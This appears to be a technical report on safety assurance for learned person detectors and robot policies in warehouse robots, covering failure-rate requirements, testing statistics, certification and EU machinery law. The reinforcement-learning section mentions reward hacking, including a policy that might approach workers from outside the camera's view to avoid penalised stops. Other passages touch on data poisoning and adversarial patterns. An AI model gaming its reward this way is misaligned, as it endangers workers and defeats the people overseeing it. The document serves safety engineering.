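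The requirement must also include a permitted failure rate, which at PL d is below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At the 263 stops a day assumed earlier, people come within range about 11 times an hour. If every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, the detector must miss fewer than about one in 11 million.

These sample requirements use invented figures, apart from the limit of one in 11 million:

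| Subject | Requirement on the model |
|---|---|
| Distance | In single images, it misses at most 1% of people within 2 metres and 3% of people between 2 and 4 metres away |
| Posture | The distance limits hold separately for people standing, bending, crouching, kneeling and lying down |
| Clothing | The limits hold separately for dark jackets, high-visibility vests and hooded cold-store suits |
| Concealment | The limits hold when a shelf or a carried box hides up to half of the body |
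| Repeated misses | In each group, it misses the same person five times in a row in at most one of 11 million encounters |
| False alarms | It causes at most one stop per hour when nobody is within 4 metres |

A low rate of false alarms per image can still mean frequent stops. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs, and they allow false detections in fewer than 1% of images. At ten images per second, that could mean a false detection every ten seconds. A car can wait until several images show the same sign, but the warehouse robot stops on a single detection.

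The limit on repeated misses is extremely hard to meet. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that a conventional backup can reduce what the learned component has to achieve. If another sensor caught 99% of the people the detector missed, the detector could miss one in 110,000 and still meet the limit. That 99% has to apply to the people the detector misses, because a scanner that finds 99% of all workers might still miss most of those reaching through a shelf.

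### Why an average score is not enough

Paterson and colleagues convert their stop-sign requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score combines the share of signs the model finds, the share of its detections that are correct and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The same score could hide a person detector's most dangerous errors. If 2% of people in the test images are crouching, the detector could miss all of them and still find 98% of people.

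Kurzidem and colleagues consider the score unsuitable for this reason. Research on driving supports their view. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that gains on conventional benchmarks may not carry over to safety-oriented measures.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be even more misleading. One sample requirement in the 2021 guidance requires an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether anyone is present. If only 5% of the images contain a person, a model that never reports anyone meets this requirement with an accuracy of 0.95. Hawkins and colleagues do warn against relying on a single measure.

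Averages also hide how long an error lasts. Suppose a model misses 10% of people in single images. Its chance of missing someone in five consecutive images depends on how the misses are related:

| Relation between misses | Calculation | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1⁵ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Concentrated among crouching people | 0.95 × 0.06⁵ + 0.05 × 0.86⁵ | About 1 in 43 |
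| Fully correlated | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |

In the middle row, we assume that 95% of people are upright and the model misses them in 6% of images, while 5% are crouching and it misses them in 86%. The average miss rate is still 10%. But even if misses are independent within each group, five misses in a row are more than 2,000 times as likely as they would be if the model missed everyone at the 10% rate.

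The Fraunhofer researchers encountered this problem in real data. Their 2,520 test images contained 7,532 labelled people, and the detector missed 1,897 (25%). The images were deliberately difficult, so this is not the rate to expect in a factory. The researchers calculated that the probability of nine consecutive misses would be below 10⁻⁵, the limit they used for PL b, but stressed that this holds only if the misses are independent.

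Their own examples suggest that the misses are not independent. The detector had trouble with people in unusual poses or clothing and people hidden behind objects they were carrying. One test showed someone bending down to tie a shoe, which takes much longer than the 0.9 seconds covered by nine images at ten per second.

The calculation also compares a probability with an hourly rate. Nine independent misses have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. At 11 encounters an hour, that gives about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is only in the range for PL a.

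Research on driving shows why long runs of missed detections matter. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software that tracks objects between images loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) reports that a state-of-the-art detector tended to miss pedestrians several times within safety-critical sequences.

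Testers should therefore count encounters rather than images, because thirty consecutive images of one crouching worker are closer to one test than to thirty. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) suggests reserving part of the permitted risk for situations in which the model cannot detect hazards reliably. For the warehouse robot, engineers could estimate how often workers crouch in dark jackets and count every such encounter as a miss.

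### What the data must contain

For a learned component, the training data largely replace a written specification. AMLAS requires these data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

Data are relevant if they resemble what the robot will encounter. For example, a requirement might be that every image comes from the same model of camera as the robot's, mounted at the same height. In the stop-sign example, the developers wanted to use German images for a car that would drive in the UK, so they had to remove signs that don't exist in the UK. Similarly, warehouse photographs taken at eye level would be unsuitable for a robot with its camera at knee height.

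Complete data cover the conditions in the requirements. Paterson and colleagues list six features, including rain, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four settings each. They want samples of every viable combination, of which there are up to 1,728. Their example has too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. Synthetic images of crouching workers could also help train the person detector, but someone would still have to test it on real images.

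Accurate data have correct labels. For the person detector, each box should enclose the whole visible body, including an outstretched hand. If the labellers draw boxes only around torsos, the model learns to ignore hands. It may still pass its tests, because the test labels contain the same mistake. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled disagreements over labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

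Balanced data contain enough examples of each important case. A dataset with equal numbers of images with and without people is still unbalanced if almost everyone in it is standing. The 2021 guidance gives the example of a model for detecting kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. For the warehouse, a safety case could require that each of the five postures account for at least 15% of the people in the training data.

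### Training, verification and deployment

The developers divide the data into three sets. They train the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. An independent team withholds the verification data until the developers consider the model ready for release. The developers should split the data by recording, not by image, because neighbouring images from one video are almost identical.

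Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, chosen by people trying to make the model fail. The warehouse team might photograph workers kneeling behind pallets or reaching through shelves in poor light. The results show where the model fails, but to estimate a failure rate, the team also needs to know how common those situations are.

A useful test is to make conditions steadily worse until the model no longer meets its requirements, then compare that limit with the worst conditions expected in normal operation. The stop-sign example does this with fog. For the warehouse robot, the team could dim the lights and compare the limit with the lighting in the darkest aisle.

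Mathematical proof can sometimes show that small changes to an image will not alter a network's output. Paterson and colleagues say that these methods do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry. Such a proof for an image of a standing worker also gives little assurance about the same worker crouching, because crouching changes far more pixels than the proof covers.

The model can still become less accurate when developers install it on the robot, because they may have to store its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on a small computer. They therefore need to repeat the verification tests on the robot's own hardware.

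The detector has to be monitored during use, but it gives no error message when it misses a person. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare a detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision model and reject images on which the two diverge. Rejecting these images raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted images, and at ten images per second the monitor could raise a false alarm every two seconds.

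*TRIM* (2026) tracks a detector's internal signals over several images to predict missed objects. The paper presents this method as a warning signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

Kurzidem and colleagues chose a different backup, conventional software that detects movement. It can detect a worker the model doesn't recognise, as long as she moves. But their cameras are fixed to the ceiling. On the warehouse robot, the whole image moves whenever the robot drives, which would make the method much harder to use.

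Field experience can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. This discovery led the developers to reconsider the hazard analysis. A person detector could make a similar mistake by finding a worker but drawing a box too small to include her arm.

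### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A developer could train the policy this way to keep the arm away from people, so that the policy itself performs the safety function. There would then be no fixed set of labelled images to inspect.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. Its requirements apply to sequences of actions, because a movement that is harmless by itself may lead to a collision ten steps later. Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three datasets. The four data criteria apply largely to the simulator, which must reproduce the robot's physics and cover its operating domain.

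The developers must also record the reward and look for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. If the warehouse robot lost points for every protective stop, its policy might learn to approach people from outside the camera's view.

They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The table compares 500 runs from random positions with 250 that began close to an obstacle:

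| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps on average | 23.5 steps on average |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy seemed to pass until the testers chose difficult starting positions. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the data stage and revise their plans. With so few runs, the difference between 57.6% and 60% could be due to chance, but the time in unsafe zones is harder to dismiss. Even the result for random starts doesn't show that the vehicle meets this requirement, because many missions could exceed 20 steps even though the average is 15.5.

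### Pretrained models

Robot makers often start with a model someone else trained. Paterson and colleagues accept this in principle. In their example, the developers reuse weights from an autonomous truck and argue that the driving scenes are similar. That argument is much harder to make for a large pretrained model whose training data the robot maker cannot inspect. AMLAS helps only partly, because it focuses mainly on conventional models such as image classifiers, not on generative AI.

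The robot maker can still check the data it uses to adapt the model to the warehouse, but it cannot show that the original training data were relevant, complete, accurate, balanced and free from poisoning. Kurzidem and colleagues note that people in most computer-vision datasets are walking or standing upright, so a pretrained detector may already be worse at finding crouching workers.

Verification therefore has to provide more of the evidence. Public test images are a poor choice because the supplier may have trained the model on them. The robot maker should instead take new photographs in the warehouse after the supplier has finished the model, and keep that version of the model fixed. Tests on these photographs could reveal a weakness in detecting crouching workers, but probably not deliberate poisoning. The supplier could reduce doubt about poisoning by letting an independent assessor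 inspect the data and training records.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model also has to decide which instructions are safe to follow. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two argument templates for cars that take instructions from their users. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both templates divide the claim by situation, such as overtaking, reversing or crossing an intersection.

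To fill in the templates, Yu and colleagues extend a conventional hazard analysis. For each situation, they list both what could go wrong and what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. Without the second list, a car that refused every instruction would look safe. They apply the method to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator.

Both claims apply well to the warehouse robot. It should refuse an instruction to lift a box over a worker's head but accept one to fetch a box from an empty aisle. Situations such as reaching into a shelf, carrying a load and passing a person would have to replace the driving situations.

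Labelling instructions "safe" or "dangerous" is less useful, because an instruction can become dangerous while the robot carries it out. "Fetch the box from shelf 4" is safe until a worker crouches in front of the shelf. The robot therefore has to keep checking whether the instruction is still safe, which again depends on the person detector. A robot can also carry out a safe instruction dangerously, for example by swinging its arm too fast.

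The evidence from SimLingo concerns a simulated car, so it does not apply to a warehouse robot. Yu and colleagues also leave ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading instructions and model uncertainty to future work. These matter in a warehouse, where "put it over there" may be a normal instruction.

### Certified products

At least one supplier says it has a certificate for a learned person detector that performs a safety function. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the Czech company's NeuraSafe camera sensor had achieved SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The sensor stops the machine when it detects a person in a critical zone. The trade paper Technický týdeník calls it the first AI-based safety sensor with a TÜV certificate and describes an orange zone in which a robot slows down and a red zone in which it stops.

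SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the limit for PL d, so the sensor alone would not be enough for the warehouse robot's stop. Invanta said it was working on higher levels. Its announcement gives no miss rates for different postures, distances or clothing. A buyer should ask for them and find out whether the certified failure rate covers the model's failures to recognise people or only faults in the electronics.

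Other certified sensors have a simpler task. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) certifies ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor from Sonair, at PL d for detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone. ADAR doesn't have to distinguish a crouching worker from a box, because it can trigger a stop for either. All About Industries gives ADAR's dangerous failure rate as below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* (2026) reports a PL c certificate for a SICK camera that measures distance by timing reflected light.

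Advertising can obscure whether a safety claim covers a learned component. LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* describes a vehicle camera that recognises people and warns the driver. The page calls the camera's communication with the vehicle "functionally safe", which is not evidence that the camera recognises people reliably. The MR-1, an industrial robot whose maker promotes it as "Physical AI", has 47 safety functions certified at PL d, according to Rocking Robots. Its object detection is based on measuring range, so this certificate is not evidence about a learned person detector either.

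IEC TS 62998-1 is a specification for sensors that protect people, whether the sensors classify people or only detect them. BSI explains that the specification bases its performance classes on the existing functional safety standards. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026) describes a draft European standard based on the specification.

Certification of humanoids' learned components is still in preparation. In June 2026, an American accreditation body approved NVIDIA's laboratory for inspecting AI systems in robots and vehicles, but ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) describes the inspections as a foundation for future certification. Agility Robotics plans to have the AI components of its humanoid Digit inspected there before another organisation certifies the robot, according to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026). A project at RPTU, a German university,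 aims to develop a certification procedure for humanoids that use vision-language-action models and work directly alongside people.

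## How much testing would support a failure-rate claim?

Testing alone can support the claim that a safety function meets PL d, but the robots have to run for about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots could do that in about four months. Those hours count only if the robots work in realistic conditions, someone notices every failure and nobody changes the software.

### The basic calculation

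Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of having none in t hours is then e^(−rt). At the limit for PL d, 10⁻⁶ per hour, the robots have a 37% chance of running for one million hours without a dangerous failure and a 5% chance of running for 3.0 million. If they do run for 3.0 million hours without one, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, because robots with a higher rate would pass this test less than one time in 20.

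| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one robot | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (PL b) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | 3.0 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (PL e) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic failures in airliners) | 3.0 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

One failure raises the test time needed for PL d to about 4.7 million hours, the point at which (1 + rt)e^(−rt) falls to 5%. The tester should decide in advance how many failures to allow. If the tester plans for none but extends the test after the first failure, a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

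Robots that meet the claimed limit can still fail the test. If their true failure rate is half the limit, the fleet has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 3.0 million hours. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

This argument about software comes from two papers published in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They used "infeasible" for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, so testing for PL d is not infeasible by their standard.

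Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that an observer whose only evidence is that a system has run for some period without failing should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. In one project they examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the remaining bugs showed up less and less often.

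According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Which hours count

For the person detector, encounters with people matter more than hours. At the 263 encounters a day assumed earlier, 3.0 million hours contain about 33 million encounters. In a warehouse with a tenth as many people, the same test would take ten times as long.

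The encounters also have to resemble those in the warehouse where the robot will work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody could reliably convert a result from one environment to another. Four months of testing among people who rarely crouch would therefore provide little evidence about the failure rate in a warehouse where people crouch all day.

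A large fleet can also make the evidence look more varied than it is. Suppose 5% of warehouses have translucent curtains that confuse the detector. If the thousand robots work in only ten warehouses, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has such a curtain, however long the test lasts. A 125-day test that starts in May would also end before winter, so it would not show whether the detector recognizes people in winter coats.

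Undetected failures also weaken the claim. The tester needs a way to find out when the detector has missed someone, such as a second sensor or people who review the video. If these checks catch only half of the dangerous failures, the test needs 6.0 million hours without a recorded failure, and if they catch a tenth, it needs 30 million.

Finally, the calculation applies to one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so a developer who fixes a bug after two million hours can't simply add later hours to that total. The same applies to retraining a model.

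### Prior evidence

A Bayesian calculation can reduce the testing needed by taking other evidence into account. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities with the test results. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on it.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷". The method then finds the prior least favourable to the robot among those that fit this belief.

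For a test without failures, that prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁷. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻⁶, where the robot is too dangerous but a test has the most trouble exposing it. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence, ε the rate it refers to and p the limit to be shown, the confidence after t hours is:

θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt))

The table uses this formula to find the failure-free hours that bring the assessor to 95% confidence in PL d:

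| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | 238 days |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 136 days |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 72 days |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 35 days |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the robot meets the claimed failure rate needs slightly more testing than the basic calculation requires. In this Bayesian calculation, confidence is the probability that the robot meets the claim, whereas in the basic calculation it limits how often a robot that doesn't meet the claim would pass the test.

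*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the Adelard paper discussed earlier, agrees that fairly high initial confidence can reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount, but that confidence still has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the verification of a simple safety subsystem, or on how often similar systems have been free of dangerous faults. This works well for the warehouse robot's safety controller.

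A development method's track record gives little support to a failure-rate claim for the person detector. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To start with 90% confidence in the new detector, the maker would need eight earlier detectors, all known to have achieved a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing each of those would have taken 30 million hours.

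The method is also easy to misuse. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious about the failure rate may not be cautious about the chance of getting through the next year without a failure. They also cite work showing that small departures from independence between test results can change the answer considerably.

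### Simulation

A simulator can skip the empty aisles and run only the encounters. If each simulated encounter takes ten seconds, 1,000 computers can run 33 million of them in less than four days. The Adelard paper says it may be feasible to test a complete system enough if developers can automate the testing or have a realistic simulation.

Results from simulated tests are only as reliable as the simulator. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) say developers should justify the simulator's realism, cover enough scenarios and run some real-world tests.

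Those real tests run into the same limit. Suppose engineers recreate 300 real encounters in the simulator, and the detector gives the same answer there as it did in reality every time. They can claim with 95% confidence that simulation and reality disagree in less than about 1% of encounters. The requirement is fewer than one miss in 11 million, so a disagreement far too rare to appear in the comparison could still mean the detector fails to meet it. Simulation is much better for finding failures than for proving they are this rare.

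### Testing rare situations and weighting the results

Testers can also save time by staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. If crouching people make up 1% of encounters, a detector that misses one in 110,000 of them reaches the permitted failure rate even if it never fails otherwise. Showing that it misses no more than that takes 330,000 staged encounters without a miss. At one a minute, a single test team would need 5,500 hours.

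This assumes that crouching people make up 1% of encounters. If they actually make up 10%, the same tests support a limit ten times weaker. The other 99% of encounters also need their own evidence and their own share of the permitted failure rate.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates simulated tests of robot policies near the boundary where a policy succeeds half the time. This efficiently identifies the conditions that cause failures, but the pass marks are far from the rates in this section. A policy can pass with a grasp success rate of 92% if it also meets four other requirements, including no collisions. Completing 1,000 test runs without a collision would support an upper limit on the collision rate of about three per 1,000 runs.

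To turn results from different situations into one failure rate, the tester has to weight each by how often it occurs. Reliability engineers call the set of frequencies an operational profile. With invented figures for the person detector:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Chance of a miss | Misses per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, good light | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 |
| Standing, poor light | 4% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
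| Crouching | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The total is about 114 misses per million encounters, and most of them involve crouching people. In a warehouse where crouching people make up 5% of encounters instead of 1%, with fewer people standing in good light, the same detector would miss about 513 per million.

Dong and colleagues apply this idea to much smaller categories. They divide the possible inputs into tiny regions of images so similar that they should have the same correct label. For each region, they estimate how likely the next input is to fall in it and how often the model gives a wrong answer there. The second estimate measures local robustness, meaning how well the model copes with small changes to an image. They multiply the two estimates for each region and add up the results.

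The researchers cannot test every region because there are far too many. For photographs, they compress each image into a few numbers, use those to estimate the frequencies, and test a sample of regions. Errors within a region may also be extremely rare, so they use a method that approaches an error in stages, each with a probability of about one in ten. With six stages, they can reach a one-in-a-million event in thousands of trials instead of millions.

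In a simple example with 62,500 regions, the model was wrong 0.30% of the time when the researchers counted every region equally and 0.49% when they weighted each region by how often inputs fell in it. The unweighted average would have understated the error rate because errors were concentrated where inputs were common.

The researchers also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks, and on a real wheeled robot, the Jackal, that recognises traffic signs. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. Adversarial training made the underwater vehicle's model more reliable. On the Jackal, it cut average precision on the test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

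The estimates are still far from PL d. Recognizing handwritten digits is a much easier task than finding people, and the best result on it was about 1.8 errors per 10,000 images. With one such decision per encounter and 11 encounters an hour, that would be about 2,000 times the permitted rate. The method also assumes that the collected images reflect actual use and that errors in different regions can be estimated independently. The researchers admit that the second assumption is hard to justify.

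### Combining a detector with a monitor

If a backup sensor catches 99% of the detector's misses, the detector can miss one person in 110,000 and the system will still meet the requirement, as calculated earlier. Testing the detector to that rate takes only 330,000 encounters, which a thousand robots would have in little more than a day.

But the engineers also have to show that the backup catches 99% of the people the detector misses. This takes about 300 missed people, all caught by the backup. At one miss per 110,000 encounters, collecting 300 misses takes 33 million encounters, the number the split was meant to avoid. The split reduces testing only if the engineers can show in some other way that the two sensors fail independently.

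Shared causes can easily make that assumption false. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss the same person. Now suppose that all the misses happen in dusty air, which affects 1% of encounters, and that each sensor misses 10% of people there. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person in 1% × 10% × 10% of encounters, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate calculated by multiplying.

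Software written by separate teams has the same problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A worker crouching behind a pallet, for example, is a hard input for most sensors.

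A short test may not reveal that the versions' failures are connected. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

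Learned monitors can help, but less than a second sensor that catches 99% of failures. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm when both the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures in the tests. If it also predicted 91% of dangerous failures, the policy itself would have to cause no more than one dangerous failure in about a million encounters.

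*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for erratic actions and lack of progress. The paper acknowledges that these two categories may not cover every failure. A robot that swings its arm smoothly into a worker while making progress on its task might trigger neither alarm. The paper also says that guaranteeing a detection rate would require data from failed runs as well as successful ones.

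### What fleet data can show

Driverless cars show how much evidence a large fleet can produce. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared 271 million driverless miles with human driving over the same distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo counted 841 fewer crashes with injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's figure for the percentage reduction. Together, the two figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles.

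With that many crashes, Waymo can estimate the rate directly. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rates of rarer events are difficult to estimate even at this scale. Supporting a claim of fewer than one death per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues also note that developers typically update driverless cars during road testing, so a fleet's total mileage may combine several versions.

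At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 13.5 million hours, roughly 200 times the 65,000 hours reported for Agility's humanoids. Even if Agility's robots had no dangerous failures, those hours would support only a claim of at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the range for PL a, and only for work behind barriers. Robot makers who want to claim more from their fleets should publish the hours, the number of encounters with people, their definition of a dangerous failure and the number that occurred.

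### Why the statistics do not cover attackers

All these calculations treat the next encounter as a random draw from the operational profile, but an attacker can choose the encounter. In the table above, the detector misses about one person in 8,800 on average. An attacker who can arrange for every worker to be crouching raises that to about one in 100, and one who finds a printed pattern that hides people from the detector may make it miss nearly everyone. Three million hours without incident don't show that the detector can withstand such a pattern, because the pattern may never have appeared in that time.

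## What does European law require?

From 20 January 2027, European law will require robot makers to protect safety-critical software and data against tampering. Some makers will also need an independent organisation to assess the learned components that protect people. Experts disagree about which components need this assessment, because the law refers to "self-evolving behaviour" and most models stop learning before they are sold.

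Both duties come from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies directly in every member state. Dealers may keep selling robots that manufacturers had already placed on the market under the directive.

### Who assesses the robot

Annex III of the regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, design the robot to meet the requirements that apply to it and sign a declaration of conformity. Annex I determines whether anyone else has to check the work:

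| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Learned systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions | Always a notified body |
| Annex I, Part B | Sensors that detect people, safety controllers | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, and otherwise a notified body |
| Not listed | Most robots | The manufacturer |

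A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products before they go on sale. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

Annex I does not list industrial robots themselves, but its Part B covers two components of the warehouse robot's stop: the laser scanner, as a device for detecting people, and the safety controller, as a "logic unit". From January, their makers can do without a notified body only if harmonised standards also cover the new requirements on tampering.

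Many existing standards are older than those requirements. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials described a review of about 670 standards. The review will lead to restrictions where a standard does not cover new subjects such as AI. Type-examination certificates issued under the directive stay valid until they expire, but the certified products must still meet any new requirements that apply to them. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers security, AI or both.

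### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III requires protection against corruption, whether accidental or intentional. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, adds that they must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The table applies the main duties to the warehouse robot:

| Duty | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not create a hazard | Plugging a laptop into the service port cannot start the arm |
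| The maker must identify and protect safety-critical software and data | Only an authorised technician can change the scanner's protective field |
| The robot must identify the software it needs to operate safely | A screen shows the version of the safety controller's program |
| The robot must collect evidence of changes, legitimate or not | A log records that someone shrank the field from two metres to 20 centimetres |
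| A log must cover interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload | An inspector can find out which program was running on the day of an accident |
| A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard | The base stops when the "run" messages from the control desk stop arriving |

The words "reasonably foreseeable" leave room for argument. An attack by a former employee with an old password is foreseeable in almost any warehouse, but one by a foreign intelligence service may not be. Recital 25 of the European Union's adopted *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) calls for proportionate measures limited to protecting the product's safety. These duties therefore do not cover the theft of a stock list.

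How much ROS 2 traffic the maker has to protect depends on the safety argument. Stopping the base doesn't rely on any of this traffic. But if the claim that the arm won't hit anyone relies on the person detector, the detector's weights and messages are safety-critical data. SROS2 could protect the messages, but the maker would need something else to protect the weights and keep the log.

A security certificate can create a presumption that the robot meets sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, as far as the certificate covers them, but only if it was issued under an official EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference is in the Official Journal. A private certificate under IEC 62443, such as Techman Robot's, can serve as evidence but does not by itself create the presumption.

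### EN 50742 and the Commission's guide

EN 50742 is the planned harmonised standard for these duties. The European standards bodies had aimed to publish it in October 2026, but national members were still voting on the final draft on 5 October, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. If the Commission has not published the standard's reference by 20 January, makers of scanners and safety controllers will probably need a notified body for this part of the assessment. Makers of unlisted robots can still assess their own products, but they must justify their security measures without the presumption of conformity.

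The draft's method has three steps. For the scanner's protective field, they might look like this:

1. **Identify what needs protection.** The field settings are critical because a smaller field makes the robot stop too late.
2. **Analyse the threats.** The engineers consider how exposed the settings are, what an attacker can do and how much time the attacker has. A settings port on the warehouse Wi-Fi is far more exposed than one under a locked cover.
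3. **Set the security level.** The engineers weigh the severity of the possible injury against the likelihood of a successful attack.

The result is a safety-related security level (SRSL) for each safety function, from 0 for completely isolated networks to 3 for a significant or critical attack potential. These levels are separate from the security levels in IEC 62443, although the numbers look similar. Disconnecting the scanner's port after installation would reduce its exposure to attack, so the stop function might need less protection.

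Manufacturers can choose between two approaches. Approach A uses the draft's own requirements, written for machine builders. Approach B uses IEC 62443, including Part 4-1 for the development process, Part 3-3 for the system and Part 4-2 for its components. A robot maker with only a Part 4-2 certificate would therefore have some, but not all, of the evidence for Approach B.

The draft also explains how to keep the required evidence of tampering. Logs must be readable, and a maker that uses a binary format must document it well enough for someone else to write a converter. Where a digital record is not reasonably possible, the machine can provide physical evidence, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens the cover.

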